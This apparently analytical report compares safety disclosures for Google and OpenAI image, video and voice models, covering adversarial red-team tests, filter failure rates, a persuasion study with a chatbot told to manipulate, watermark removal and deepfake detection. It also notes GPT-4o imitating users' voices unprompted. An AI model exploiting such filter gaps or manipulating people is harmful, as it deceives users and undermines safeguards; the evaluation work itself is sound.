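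Google DeepMind describes the FSF as a complement to its other safety practices, which deal with risks outside the framework's scope. A generator's harms can therefore be addressed even when the FSF isn't applied to it. Sexual deepfakes and hateful images, for example, can do serious damage without approaching the "severe scale" in the CCLs, and content-safety tests are the natural place to look for them.

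This case is strong for Veo, Imagen and Lyria, but it relies on a definition of a frontier model that is newer than some of the cards. Google published the Lyria 3 and Veo 3.1 Lite cards under version 3.0 of the framework, which didn't define the term. The Veo 3.1 Lite card came out nine days before the definition did. Readers of those cards have to infer that the models were out of scope, because Google doesn't say so. Google could remove the doubt by adding one sentence to each card.

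It is weaker for Omni Flash, which combines Gemini with the company's media generators. Google Cloud describes the 1.1 preview as a single model that answers in text as well as video. If the text answers draw on most of Gemini's knowledge, the usual written test questions about weapons and hacking would work on the model with little change. The May card has no data on whether the model's reasoning comes near that of other Gemini models.

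Google also gives FSF verdicts for Gemini 3 Pro Image and Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, so producing images doesn't by itself put a model outside the framework. Excluding Omni Flash because it makes video would be odd. It would be more consistent for Google to assess it, explain which tested model it resembles, or state that it isn't a frontier model.

### Harmful manipulation as a route to coverage

The CCL for harmful manipulation is the strongest reason to apply the framework to voice and video models. A model reaches this level if, through its interactions with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" in a way that could reasonably lead to additional harm at severe scale. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and warns that it may change substantially.

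A conversational voice model fits this definition well because it interacts directly with people, can adapt what it says to their reactions, and can hold many conversations at once. The company includes a frontier statement in the cards for its audio models, so it accepts that the framework is relevant to them. It is unclear whether tests of written conversation are good evidence about spoken conversation.

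For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind recruited 610 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. One group discussed a topic with a chatbot through text rather than speech. The chatbot had instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The other group read flashcards with common arguments. The researchers measured how far people's opinions moved and whether they were willing to donate to a cause or sign a petition.

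The highest odds ratio for belief change was 3.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro later matched it. An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome in two groups. If, hypothetically, 20% of the flashcard readers had changed their minds, their odds would be 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by 3.6 gives odds of 0.9 for the chatbot group, which would mean about 47% of them changed their minds. A result below the alert threshold can therefore still be a considerable effect.

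Google DeepMind again used one-on-one conversations to test Gemini 3.7 Flash, and found that the model had some influence on beliefs and behaviour, but below the alert threshold. It acknowledged that test conditions "may under-elicit capabilities" and that attackers could operate at a larger scale. The August verdict on audio is based on tests of two models, neither of which can generate speech.

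This doesn't prove that speech is more manipulative than text. In the Gemini 3 Pro study, that model used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro but wasn't measurably better at changing minds. A warm voice might likewise sound more persuasive without having more effect. Some people may even trust a synthetic voice less than text.

Standalone video is harder to fit into the definition, because the CCL refers to change "over the course of interactions with the model" and people who watch a Veo clip don't interact with Veo. The broader description of the domain doesn't require interaction. It covers models whose manipulative capabilities people could misuse to cause large-scale harm. A convincing fake video of a political leader announcing a military attack could fit that description but not the CCL. Google sets only moderate security requirements here on the grounds that such harm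 develops relatively slowly and that society can defend itself, but neither reason is reassuring about a fake that spreads within an hour.

A better argument for including video doesn't depend on calling Veo a frontier model. In the FSF, the company commits to testing models with "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations", so that the results also reflect the systems people are likely to build with them. A scammer or propagandist could have Gemini write and adapt the message while a speech or video generator supplies a realistic person to deliver it. That combination is a system built with a frontier model, and it interacts with its target. On this reading, Gemini's manipulation test should include the generated voice and face, even if the generators never need their own assessment.

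A more persuasive scam call may well fall far short of the severe scale of harm that the CCL requires, but expecting that result is not a reason to skip the test. OpenAI has adapted some of its own severe-risk tests to image generation, so a new kind of output doesn't make such testing impossible.

Google could add to its existing study a group that hears the same model speak. With 300 people in each group and about half of them changing their minds, the 95% margin of error on the difference between speech and text would be about eight percentage points. The study could then detect a large effect of voice, but not a small one. A similar group could watch an animated speaker to test video.

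## Comparing Google's cards with OpenAI's for images, video and voice

OpenAI competes with Google in images, video and voice, and publishes safety documents for all three. These documents show what a developer can disclose, so they help a reader tell whether a gap in a Google card is normal for the industry. OpenAI's counterpart to Google DeepMind's index of model cards is *Deployment safety*.

### Choosing cards to compare

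The two cards should cover the same kind of output. Comparing the Imagen 4 card with OpenAI's system card for a flagship text model would mostly show that companies write more about their flagships. The cards should also be close in date, because both companies have changed what they publish. These are the closest matches:

- For Imagen 4 (May 2025), OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers image generation and dates from March of that year.
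- For Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (February 2026), OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), from April.
- For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image (June 2026) and Nano Banana 2.1 (October 2026), OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), from September.
- For Veo 3 (May 2025) and, less closely, Gemini Omni Flash (May 2026), the system card for OpenAI's video generator Sora 2, from September 2025.
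- For Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (March 2026) and Gemini 3.5 Audio (August 2026), OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), from July.

Readers also need to check whether the developer tested the model alone or the whole product with its filters, because the results can differ greatly. When OpenAI gave Images 2.0 prompts meant to produce forbidden pictures, 22.0% of the images broke its rules, but only 0.87% would have got past the filters. Google DeepMind tested Veo with its filters on, so its findings should be compared with OpenAI's figures for images that get past the filters.

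### ChatGPT Images 2.0 with and without its filters

In OpenAI's Images 2.0, classifiers examine each request before it reaches the image model and block those that break the rules. A "safety reasoning model" then checks the text and pictures that go into the generator, and checks the finished image before the user sees it.

To measure these layers, OpenAI let the model draw a picture for each adversarial prompt and had an automated grader judge it ten times, using the consensus to decide whether it was a violation. OpenAI then worked out which of the violating pictures each filter would have caught. It did this for the standard mode and for "thinking" mode, in which the model can reason and search the web before it draws.

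| Result | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the image filter | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt filter | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by at least one filter | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Unsafe images shown, as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

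The last row depends on how often the model makes a forbidden image and how often the filters miss one:

unsafe images shown = share that break the rules × share of those missed

The share of unsafe images reaching users would be about 0.87% in standard mode (0.220 × 0.039) and about 0.84% in thinking mode (0.067 × 0.125). The filters miss one unsafe image in eight in thinking mode, compared with one in 25 in standard mode, but the overall shares are similar because OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn harmful requests into harmless images. Thinking mode would therefore look more dangerous based on the filters' success rate alone and safer based on the model's behavior alone.

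The table also shows why OpenAI uses two filters. In standard mode, the prompt filter caught 60 of the 87 bad pictures that the image filter missed.

All these results depend on how accurate the grader is. In standard mode, it passed 2,427 images as safe. If 2% of those broke the rules and the filters missed them too, about 49 unsafe images would have reached users on top of the 27 that OpenAI counted.

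### The results for ChatGPT Images 2.5

ChatGPT Images 2.5 comes with two models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare. In the September card, OpenAI compares both with Images 2.0 on the same adversarial prompts. Each prompt has one of three outcomes: a safe image, a block, or an unsafe image that the safeguards would have let through.

| Model | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown | Share of unsafe generations stopped |
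|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 95.3% |
| Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% | 93.2% |
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% | 93.4% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it and does not appear in OpenAI's card. For Sunburst, it is 21.9 / (21.9 + 1.09), or about 95%. The filters stopped about 93% for Images 2.0 and about the same for Flare. Flare's lower rate of unsafe images therefore comes from the model producing safe images more often, not from better filtering.

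This calculation assumes that every prompt counted under OpenAI's second outcome, "Unsafe Generation Blocked", would have produced an unsafe image. But OpenAI defines that outcome as any adversarial prompt that its safeguards blocked, which may include prompts that would have produced a harmless image. If so, the true share of unsafe images stopped is lower than 95%. OpenAI also marks a higher share of blocks as better, which is confusing because a model that never drew anything unsafe would need no blocks.

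The overall rate hides large differences between types of content. These are the results for Sunburst:

| Category | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 97% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 95% |
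| Political content | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 96% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 94% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |
| Other, such as religious figures | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 94% |

For sexual content, nearly all the protection comes from blocking, since only about one prompt in ten led to a safe image. The filters were weakest on wrongdoing, where they stopped 78% of unsafe generations. Wrongdoing is also the only category where the new models showed more unsafe images than Images 2.0, whose rate was 2.45%.

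#### How much the differences mean

None of the differences in unsafe images shown is statistically significant, overall or in any category. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which suits two models that have answered the same prompts. The test uses only the prompts on which one model failed and the other didn't. If those failures are split unevenly enough between the models, chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

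OpenAI made 60 such comparisons and didn't adjust for their number. With a 5% threshold, about three would look significant by chance even if the models were identical. Twelve looked significant, all of them concerning safe images or blocks. The evidence that the new models turn harmful prompts into safe pictures more often is therefore stronger than the evidence that fewer unsafe pictures reach users.

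OpenAI's September card doesn't give the number of prompts in each category, but the percentages suggest that some tests may have been small. The smallest set that fits all the extremism results is 39 prompts. If that was the size, the 2.56% for Images 2.0 was a single picture, and Sunburst's perfect score is weak evidence, because a model with no failures in 39 attempts could still have a true failure rate of about 7%. For sexual content, the smallest set that fits is 193 prompts, in which case the drop from 2.07% for Images 2.0 to 0.52% for Sunburst was from four pictures to one.

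The overall rates would fit a set of 3,112 prompts, the size of the April test, with 34 unsafe pictures for Sunburst, 44 for Flare and 51 for Images 2.0. These counts are inferences, since larger sets could give the same percentages.

If the September test did use 3,112 prompts, Images 2.0 failed almost twice as often as in April, when 27 unsafe pictures got through. OpenAI doesn't explain the change. It may have used different prompts, a different grader or different product settings. Readers should therefore compare rates only within one card. Comparing April's 0.87% for Images 2.0 with September's 1.09% for Sunburst would suggest that the product had become less safe, but the side-by-side test suggests it became safer.

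OpenAI cautions that the rates don't show how often ordinary users see unsafe images, because it designed the prompts to cause violations. It also notes that the automated labels may contain errors, that the categories differ in size, and that the findings apply only to this fixed set of prompts and to the models and safeguards as OpenAI configured them.

The first caveat matters because of the scale of use. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), people were creating more than three billion images a week with its products. Suppose, for illustration, that one prompt in 10,000 was as hostile as those in the test. At a failure rate of 1.09%, about 3,300 unsafe images would get through each week. If hostile prompts were a hundred times rarer, the number would be about 33. Readers would need both the failure rate and the share of hostile prompts to estimate the harm, but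 OpenAI's card gives only the failure rate.

Even with these gaps, readers can learn far more from OpenAI's card than from Google's. OpenAI says its new models perform "on par with or better than" Images 2.0, which is almost exactly how Google DeepMind compared Imagen 4 with Imagen 3. But OpenAI also publishes the rates behind its summary, so readers can see the weak result for wrongdoing and the lack of a significant improvement. The cards for Gemini's image models don't include even a summary of this kind.

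### Biology questions answered in pictures

OpenAI's counterpart to the Frontier Safety Framework is its Preparedness Framework. It tracks three categories of severe risk: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each category has a "High" threshold, and OpenAI applies stronger safeguards to models that reach it.

OpenAI tested whether someone could learn to do harm from pictures made by Images 2.0. Its testers used prompts that might produce, for example, an infographic to help a novice make a biotoxin. An expert on biological weapons examined the images and found that "in limited cases" they were accurate enough to potentially help a novice. OpenAI didn't test for cyber attacks or self-improvement because an image model can't write and run code.

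For Images 2.5, OpenAI adapted the biology and cyber tests that it already used for language models:

1. It gave the image model a question from the existing test.
2. It told the model to draw a picture containing written reasoning, as on a sheet of scratch paper, and a final answer.
3. It graded only the final answer in the picture, by the same criteria as for a language model.

The written reasoning gives the model a chance to work through a hard question, as a language model can. OpenAI concluded that neither Sunburst nor Flare crossed the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity. It again did not test for self-improvement before ruling it out.

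This method tests the model's knowledge through answers in its own medium. It may underestimate that knowledge, because a picture has limited room for text and a spelling mistake could spoil a correct answer. It also doesn't test for what worried the expert in April, because a model could do poorly on exam questions and still draw a clear diagram of a dangerous procedure. OpenAI doesn't publish the scores, so readers can't see how close the models came to the threshold.

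OpenAI nonetheless treats Images 2.5 as if it had reached High in biology, and calls this precautionary. The April findings are a good reason for caution, since the new model draws more accurate infographics than the one whose pictures the expert examined. In practice, a safety reasoning model checks all the generator's inputs and outputs against an image version of OpenAI's biology rules. Automated systems and human reviewers also look for patterns of misuse, and OpenAI may suspend the accounts responsible.

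For Images 2.0, OpenAI tested this biology filter on 772 images and reports that it caught violations and avoided false alarms about as well as its text filters. OpenAI publishes no rates for either, so this part of the card is as hard to check as most of Google's.

OpenAI's current practice differs from its own earlier practice nearly as sharply as it does from Google's. When OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o in March 2025, it ran no new Preparedness evaluations. It relied on its earlier assessment of GPT-4o, much as Google DeepMind now relies on its assessment of Gemini 3.1 Pro for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image. Yet OpenAI had already recognised that the feature could draw on all of the model's knowledge and reliably put text into pictures, the two abilities needed to make a dangerous infographic. It also wrote that building image generation directly into ChatGPT created risks that its earlier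 image models did not pose. Within 13 months, OpenAI had begun testing the generated images themselves.

### Watermarks and Images 2.6

OpenAI has also adopted SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark. In April 2026, OpenAI described the watermark in Images 2.0 only as imperceptible and robust, and said it had internal tools to detect the watermark. By September, it was using SynthID for images made in ChatGPT, in its coding product Codex, and through its programming interface (API).

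The watermark supplements C2PA metadata, an industry standard for attaching a record of origin to a file. Metadata can hold more detail, but it can be lost when someone takes a screenshot or when a site strips it from an uploaded image. A watermark is part of the picture, so it may survive both. OpenAI's cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 and Google's card for Imagen 4 don't report how often detection succeeds after someone crops, compresses or edits an image.

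Images 2.6 replaced this version within two months. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), published on 4 November, announces faster generation, more precise editing and animated GIFs. By then people were making four billion images a week with OpenAI's products. According to OpenAI's index, the new model's system card covers safety evaluations, safeguards and image provenance. Readers should use that card for the current product and check whether it includes tests of animation. A sequence of harmless frames can add up to a forbidden scene, so results for still pictures may not apply to animations.

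### Sora 2 and Google's video cards

OpenAI's card for Sora 2 came out four months after the first Veo 3 card, and both models generate video with sound. For each of several types of forbidden content, OpenAI published how often its safeguards kept unsafe videos from users and how often they let harmless ones through. Nearly all of these rates were above 95%. Google DeepMind doesn't publish either rate for Veo.

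The two companies are closer in how they describe restrictions. OpenAI launched Sora 2 without letting users upload videos or photorealistic pictures of people, and Google DeepMind held back speech editing in Omni Flash. But the Omni Flash card appeared about eight months after OpenAI's and still contained no test results for forbidden content. On bias, Google usefully disclosed that Veo 3 tends to show people with lighter skin.

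### Voice tests for GPT-4o in 2024

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) is too old to describe current products, but it shows that a developer can measure several of the risks that speech adds. OpenAI recruited more than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, and turned some of their findings into repeatable tests.

| Test | Early model or text | Released model or audio |
|---|---|---|
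| Refuses to identify a speaker by voice | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Names the source of a famous quotation | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Responds properly to questions about a speaker's traits | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Gives a safe answer to a harmful request | 0.95 (text) | 0.93 (audio) |
| Avoids refusing a harmless request | 0.81 (text) | 0.82 (audio) |

In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o began to imitate the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI trained the model to use a few preset voices, which it had created with actors, and added a classifier that ended the conversation if the output voice changed.

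In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful change of voice (a recall of 1.0). About one alarm in 25 was false in English and one in 20 in other languages (a precision of 0.96 and 0.95). These results apply to the whole product and don't show that the model itself had stopped imitating people. OpenAI acknowledged that the model sometimes still did.

For speaker identification, OpenAI tested both whether the model refused when it should and whether it answered when it should. The model was supposed to refuse to identify a celebrity from a random sentence, but to name Abraham Lincoln if someone recited the opening of the Gettysburg Address. A model that refused everything would have failed the second part.

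OpenAI drew a similar distinction for questions about a speaker's traits. It wanted GPT-4o to refuse to guess a speaker's intelligence, religion or occupation, because a voice is not good evidence for these, but allowed it to answer cautiously about accent. The released model still responded wrongly to about one in six such questions.

Google could compare Gemini's safety in text and audio, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o. OpenAI converted its written safety tests into synthetic speech, played them to the model and graded a transcript of each reply. It concluded that safety training carried over well from text to speech. The scores are close, at 0.95 for text and 0.93 for audio, but they mean that 5% of answers were unsafe in text and 7% in audio, a relative increase of 40%. OpenAI gives no margin of error, so the difference could be due to chance.

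OpenAI also checked whether the model's refusals depended on who was speaking. It used 27 English voice samples from people in many countries and found no variation in refusals. It warned that synthetic speech might not represent emotional intonation, background noise or several people talking at once, and that a transcript doesn't capture anything harmful in the sound of the reply.

### GPT-Live-1 and GPT-Live-1.1

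GPT-Live-1, OpenAI's voice model from July 2026, can listen and speak at the same time. It passes harder questions to another model (GPT-5.5 at launch). OpenAI compared it with the model behind Advanced Voice Mode, its previous voice product. One test used prompts from users who had agreed to share their recordings, and another used synthetic speech designed to cover rare and difficult cases. Higher scores are better.

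| Category | Real prompts: old model | Real prompts: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic prompts: old model | Synthetic prompts: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
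| Hate | Not given | Not given | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | Not given | Not given | 0.61 | 0.97 |

The gains are large, especially for illicit behaviour, but the choice of prompts exaggerates them. OpenAI built the first test around cases where the old model had given less than ideal answers, and the second around areas where it expected its existing models to do badly. A new model that failed just as often overall, but on different prompts, would look better on such a test. GPT-Live-1's scores are still informative, more so than its improvement over the old model.

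The most worrying result is for emotional reliance. On real prompts, the score fell from 0.88 to 0.82, which OpenAI calls a slight regression that isn't statistically significant. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, but a difference of this size would be significant in an ordinary comparison of two independent samples with more than about 270 prompts per model. The test was therefore probably too small to rule out a real decline. The score on synthetic prompts rose, but OpenAI warns that those results may not carry over to real use, where conversations are longer and more ambiguous.

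For the test on real prompts, OpenAI says it transcribes the audio before generating and evaluating the model's response, so it is unclear whether GPT-Live-1 received the recording or the transcript. If it received the transcript, the test couldn't detect failures caused by tone or noise. OpenAI states that the synthetic test used speech as input.

OpenAI discloses less about imitation and speaker identification than it did in 2024. Red teamers tested the model for both, without the product's other safeguards. OpenAI reports that voice cloning and impersonation were "policy-compliant by default", but it gives no success rate for imitation or identification. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026) adds that ChatGPT uses predefined voices and has safeguards against imitating real people. On 31 July, OpenAI also began adding SynthID to supported audio from GPT-Live and extended its public verification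 tool to audio.

OpenAI's July tests concerned ChatGPT, and products that other companies build with GPT-Live-1 may behave differently. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live-1 in the API*, developers can set the conversation's tone, pace and style, and can have GPT-Live-1 pass difficult questions to a third-party model. In the July card, OpenAI relies on its own models' safeguards for this delegated work, and it ran its tests with delegation switched on to match ChatGPT. Those results don't show how safe a product is when another company's model supplies the answers.

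For severe risks, OpenAI's approach to voice resembles Google's. OpenAI skipped the self-improvement tests because GPT-Live-1 was "less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking across several intelligence evaluations", nearly the same argument Google DeepMind used for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. An internal group judged that without delegation the model couldn't plausibly reach High in any category, but the card contains no biology or cyber scores. OpenAI does explain that the voice model has limited scope for cyber attacks because it can't run code and has few tools of its own.

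The July results may not describe the current model. *GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), reports that OpenAI released GPT-Live-1.1 to paying ChatGPT users on 15 October and to developers on 20 November, Beijing time. The newer model recognises letters and numbers more reliably and follows instructions better. Developers can again choose which model does the background work. OpenAI's index lists a separate system card for GPT-Live-1.1, where readers can check for new figures on emotional reliance and any measurement of imitation.

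### What each company leaves out

The table covers the image, video and audio cards discussed above and the main results that Google publishes in a parent card or technical report.

| Subject | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden images | A comparison in words for Imagen 4; no result for the Gemini image models | Rates by outcome and category for Images 2.5 |
| Forbidden video | Findings in words for Veo; none for Omni Flash in May 2026 | Rates by category for Sora 2 |
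| Spoken harmful requests | A general finding for Gemini 2.5; none in the later audio cards | Scores for GPT-4o and GPT-Live-1 |
| Voice imitation | No result | Measured for GPT-4o; in words for GPT-Live-1 |
| Speaker identification | No result | Measured for GPT-4o; a red-teaming topic for GPT-Live-1 |
| Severe-risk tests in the new kind of output | None reported under the FSF | Biology and cyber for Images 2.5, without scores |
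| Manipulation | Tested in text on parent models | Not a tracked category in the framework |
| How the model depicts different groups | Skin-tone skew in Veo 3, without figures | No result for Images 2.0 or 2.5 |
| Quality against competitors | Hundreds of scores for the Gemini image models | None in the cards for Images 2.0, Images 2.5 or GPT-Live-1 |

Google is ahead on several of these subjects. Its framework covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI's three tracked categories don't include, and Google has tested Gemini models for this risk, although only in text. Google DeepMind names the architecture of Imagen 4 and explains how it filtered and captioned the training images. OpenAI's card for Images 2.5 gives only a general account of the data and doesn't describe the architecture. For speech, Google's warnings about accents and voices that change in Live Translate are more specific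 than anything in the GPT-Live-1 card about translation quality.

OpenAI's numbers also have limits. OpenAI gave exact counts for Images 2.0 but not for Images 2.5 or GPT-Live-1, so readers can't calculate proper margins of error for those two. The two image cards don't report how often the filters block harmless requests, though OpenAI had measured unnecessary refusals for GPT-4o and Sora 2.

No outside group has replicated the results in these cards. OpenAI wrote or selected the prompts, set the grading rules and ran the tests. An outsider could try similar prompts on the public product, but without the original prompts and grader, a different result wouldn't prove OpenAI wrong.

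The cards also don't show what happens in representative traffic, the ordinary mix of requests that users send. OpenAI writes in the GPT-Live-1 card that its monitoring enables it to "measure prevalence", meaning how common unsafe content is in actual use, but the card gives no such figure.

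## Checking the cards against outside tests and incidents

Journalists, fact-checkers and academics have tested several of Google's generators and collected examples of misuse. A reader can check whether this evidence supports a specific claim in a card, contradicts it or has no bearing on it. The answer depends on whether the outsiders studied the same model version, kind of input and product filters as the company, and on how many prompts they used and how they chose them.

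### Veo's deepfakes and dedicated tools

Google DeepMind claims that Veo 3 produces lower-quality deepfakes than dedicated tools do. This is the best claim to test because outsiders can repeat the comparison. In its technical report, Google DeepMind adds that Veo 3 was prone to small errors "that mark videos as clearly fake". The model also tended to produce cinematic footage with frequent cuts and dramatic angles, which the company thought would make it harder to create realistic coercive videos.

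The closest outside test covers Veo 3.1. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 describe real videos of people speaking in public, then gave the descriptions to seven video generators. They asked volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, to tell real clips from fake ones. The volunteers also saw fakes from two existing collections, CelebDF++ and DeepSpeak v2, made with dedicated tools that swap faces, animate portraits or match lips to speech. In each of 232 sessions, a volunteer judged 30 silent five-second clips, half of them fake.

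| Source of the clips | Judgements | Called fake |
|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 118 | 47.5% |
| All fakes in CelebDF++ | 1,152 | 74.5% |
| All fakes in DeepSpeak v2 | 1,151 | 69.8% |
| HifiFace (in CelebDF++) | 48 | 41.7% |
| InSwapper (in CelebDF++) | 46 | 43.5% |
| LatentSync (in DeepSpeak v2) | 223 | 45.3% |
| Real videos in DF26 | 1,150 | 24.0% |

Volunteers recognised fewer than half of the Veo 3.1 clips as fake. The margin of error is about nine percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap between Veo and the averages for the two collections. However, HifiFace, InSwapper and LatentSync fooled people about as often as Veo did. These results don't fit Google DeepMind's description of Veo as "worse" than dedicated tools, though it didn't name the tools it had in mind. Veo 3.1 did better than the typical dedicated tool in this study and about as well as the best ones.

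Volunteers called 24% of the real videos fake, so flawless fakes would also be called fake about 24% of the time. They called 47.5% of Veo's clips fake, so they still noticed something wrong in some of them, but "clearly fake" is no longer a fair description.

This doesn't prove that Google DeepMind was wrong in May 2025. Shykula and colleagues tested a later version without sound, although the company considered speech a particular weakness of Veo 3. They also gave Veo only written descriptions, so its clips didn't have to resemble a particular person, as a deepfake must. Starting from a picture might make Veo's fakes more convincing, but the study didn't test this. It did test three other generators both ways. Volunteers recognised 45% of LTX 2.3's clips as fake when it worked from text, but only 25% when it started from a frame of real video. Wan 2.2 showed a similar drop, from 52% to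 34%, while HunyuanVideo 1.5 barely changed.

The claim may therefore have been true of Veo 3, but it is not a safe description of Veo 3.1.

For Gemini Omni Flash, the evidence comes from reviewers. In *Google’s Veo 3 AI video generator is a slop monger’s dream*, a reviewer uploaded photos of themselves to Veo 3 and asked for a video with specific dialogue, but Veo did not comply. Johnson (2026) had more success with Omni Flash in *Google’s new anything-to-anything AI model is wild*. She uploaded a selfie video and asked for clips of herself eating spaghetti, sitting on a plane and biting into a baguette at the Eiffel Tower. Her husband knew she was testing an AI video tool but believed she had really eaten the pasta, and noticed only that the bowl looked unfamiliar. Johnson herself found flaws, such as a woman who appeared twice in the background of the plane.

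One reviewer's clips can't establish how often Omni produces a convincing fake. They also don't test the company's restriction on speech editing, because Johnson didn't ask for dialogue. But they show that readers shouldn't apply the Veo 3 card's reassurance to Omni Flash, whose May 2026 card contains no claim about the quality of deepfakes.

Whether Omni checks for consent is a separate question. According to The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model* (2026), users who want an avatar must record themselves speaking a series of numbers aloud. Johnson describes an ordinary upload instead. It would be useful to test whether Omni accepts footage of a second person, uploaded with that person's permission.

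### How well SynthID works as a safeguard

In the Veo 3 card, Google DeepMind writes that SynthID can mitigate the risk of deepfakes "in part". The watermark can help only if it survives ordinary handling of the file, someone checks for it, and the check is accurate.

Google says it designed SynthID to survive changes such as cropping. In *AI Fools Itself*, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) ran a small test of this for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims and rates news sources. They removed the visible marks from five Nano Banana Pro images and asked Gemini about them, and it identified all five as AI-generated. This is encouraging, but a tool that detected only 55% of such images would still get all five right about one time in 20. The test also covered only one kind of change, and only in still images. Better evidence would include separate detection rates for each common change, such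 as compression or cropping, in images, video and audio.

A watermark is valuable because other detection methods do badly on Veo. Shykula and colleagues tested nine deepfake detectors that look for visual traces instead of a watermark. Each detector's score is the chance that it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip, so 50% is no better than guessing. On Veo 3.1, eight of the nine scored below 50%, and the best scored 76.6%. After the researchers retrained that detector on clips from HunyuanVideo, another generator, its score on Veo rose to 95.6%. Detectors can therefore learn to recognise Veo's output.

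Google has gradually let more people check for the watermark. In January 2026, a company spokesperson told NewsGuard that users could check images in the Gemini app. By May, they could check Omni videos in the app, in Chrome and in Google Search. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* that Google opened its detector for images, video and audio to everyone in October. Novak (2026) notes in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* that the detector recognises only media made with tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao.

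A negative result therefore doesn't show that a picture is real. Chomnalez and Marchl made 20 videos with OpenAI's Sora, removed the visible marks and asked Gemini two questions about each. Gemini failed to identify the video as AI-generated in 31 of 40 answers. It treated one fake, of an immigration officer arresting a six-year-old, as consistent with news reports. A Google spokesperson replied that the company had announced verification only for content from its own AI.

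A positive result can mislead too. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that Google's detector labelled five images posted by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, which the politicians denied. Google updated the tool after the investigation. The denials don't settle whether anyone had used AI on the images. The label is also ambiguous, because it covers both an invented scene and a real photograph with a small AI edit. Novak found a related problem when Gemini wrongly identified an AI-generated picture of Donald Trump, the politician Ken Paxton and a McDonald's mascot as a real photo of the two men with the mascot added.

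Even rare false alarms matter when most of the pictures people check are real. Suppose a newsroom checks 10,000 pictures, 100 of which carry the watermark. If the tool found all 100 but wrongly flagged one in 1,000 unmarked pictures, it would raise about ten false alarms, so roughly one flag in 11 would be wrong.

The larger problem is that many viewers don't check at all. Annie Lab's *False* (2025) describes a fake television report about a flooded street in Mexico City that viewers took for real news, even though it had a visible Veo logo as well as SynthID. 404 Media found a Veo-marked video about police clearing a homeless camp in Washington, with 146,000 views, and had to scroll past many approving comments to find any that called it fake. *AI demonstration videos distort reality at a time of genuine global protests*, by the Australian news agency AAP, reports that Veo's logo appeared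 on fake protest footage. If people overlook a visible logo, an invisible watermark is unlikely to protect them while they scroll. It is more useful to a fact-checker who investigates a clip after it has spread, so the Veo 3 card is right to include the words "in part".

### Inflammatory and racist videos

Google DeepMind also wrote in the Veo 3 card that it had found policy violations in its tests and mitigated "specific issues" before launch. Two investigations in mid-2025 are relevant to that claim.

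For TIME's *Google’s Veo 3 Can Make Deepfakes of Riots, Election Fraud, Conflict* (2025), journalists made realistic videos of an election worker putting ballots through a shredder, researchers in China with a bat in their laboratory, and a Pakistani mob burning a Hindu temple. The assurance tests for Veo 3 had covered misinformation, so the videos show that the model could still produce harmful material in a category Google had tested. They don't contradict the card, because Google never claimed to have fixed everything.

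Richards (2025), in *Racist AI-generated videos are the newest slop*, collected racist and antisemitic clips from TikTok for the watchdog Media Matters. The most popular had 14.2 million views and showed a white police officer opening fire after spotting a Black person. Richards says only that users "seemingly" made the clips with Veo 3. All of them ran for at most eight seconds or consisted of segments that short. Some also had a Veo label, but for others the only further evidence was a hashtag about AI or obvious visual errors, which would fit other generators too. Clip length is also a less useful clue now that Omni 1.1 Flash can extend a scene to 40 seconds, as Blake (2026) reports in *Gemini Omni Can Now Direct AI Video and Finish in 4K*.

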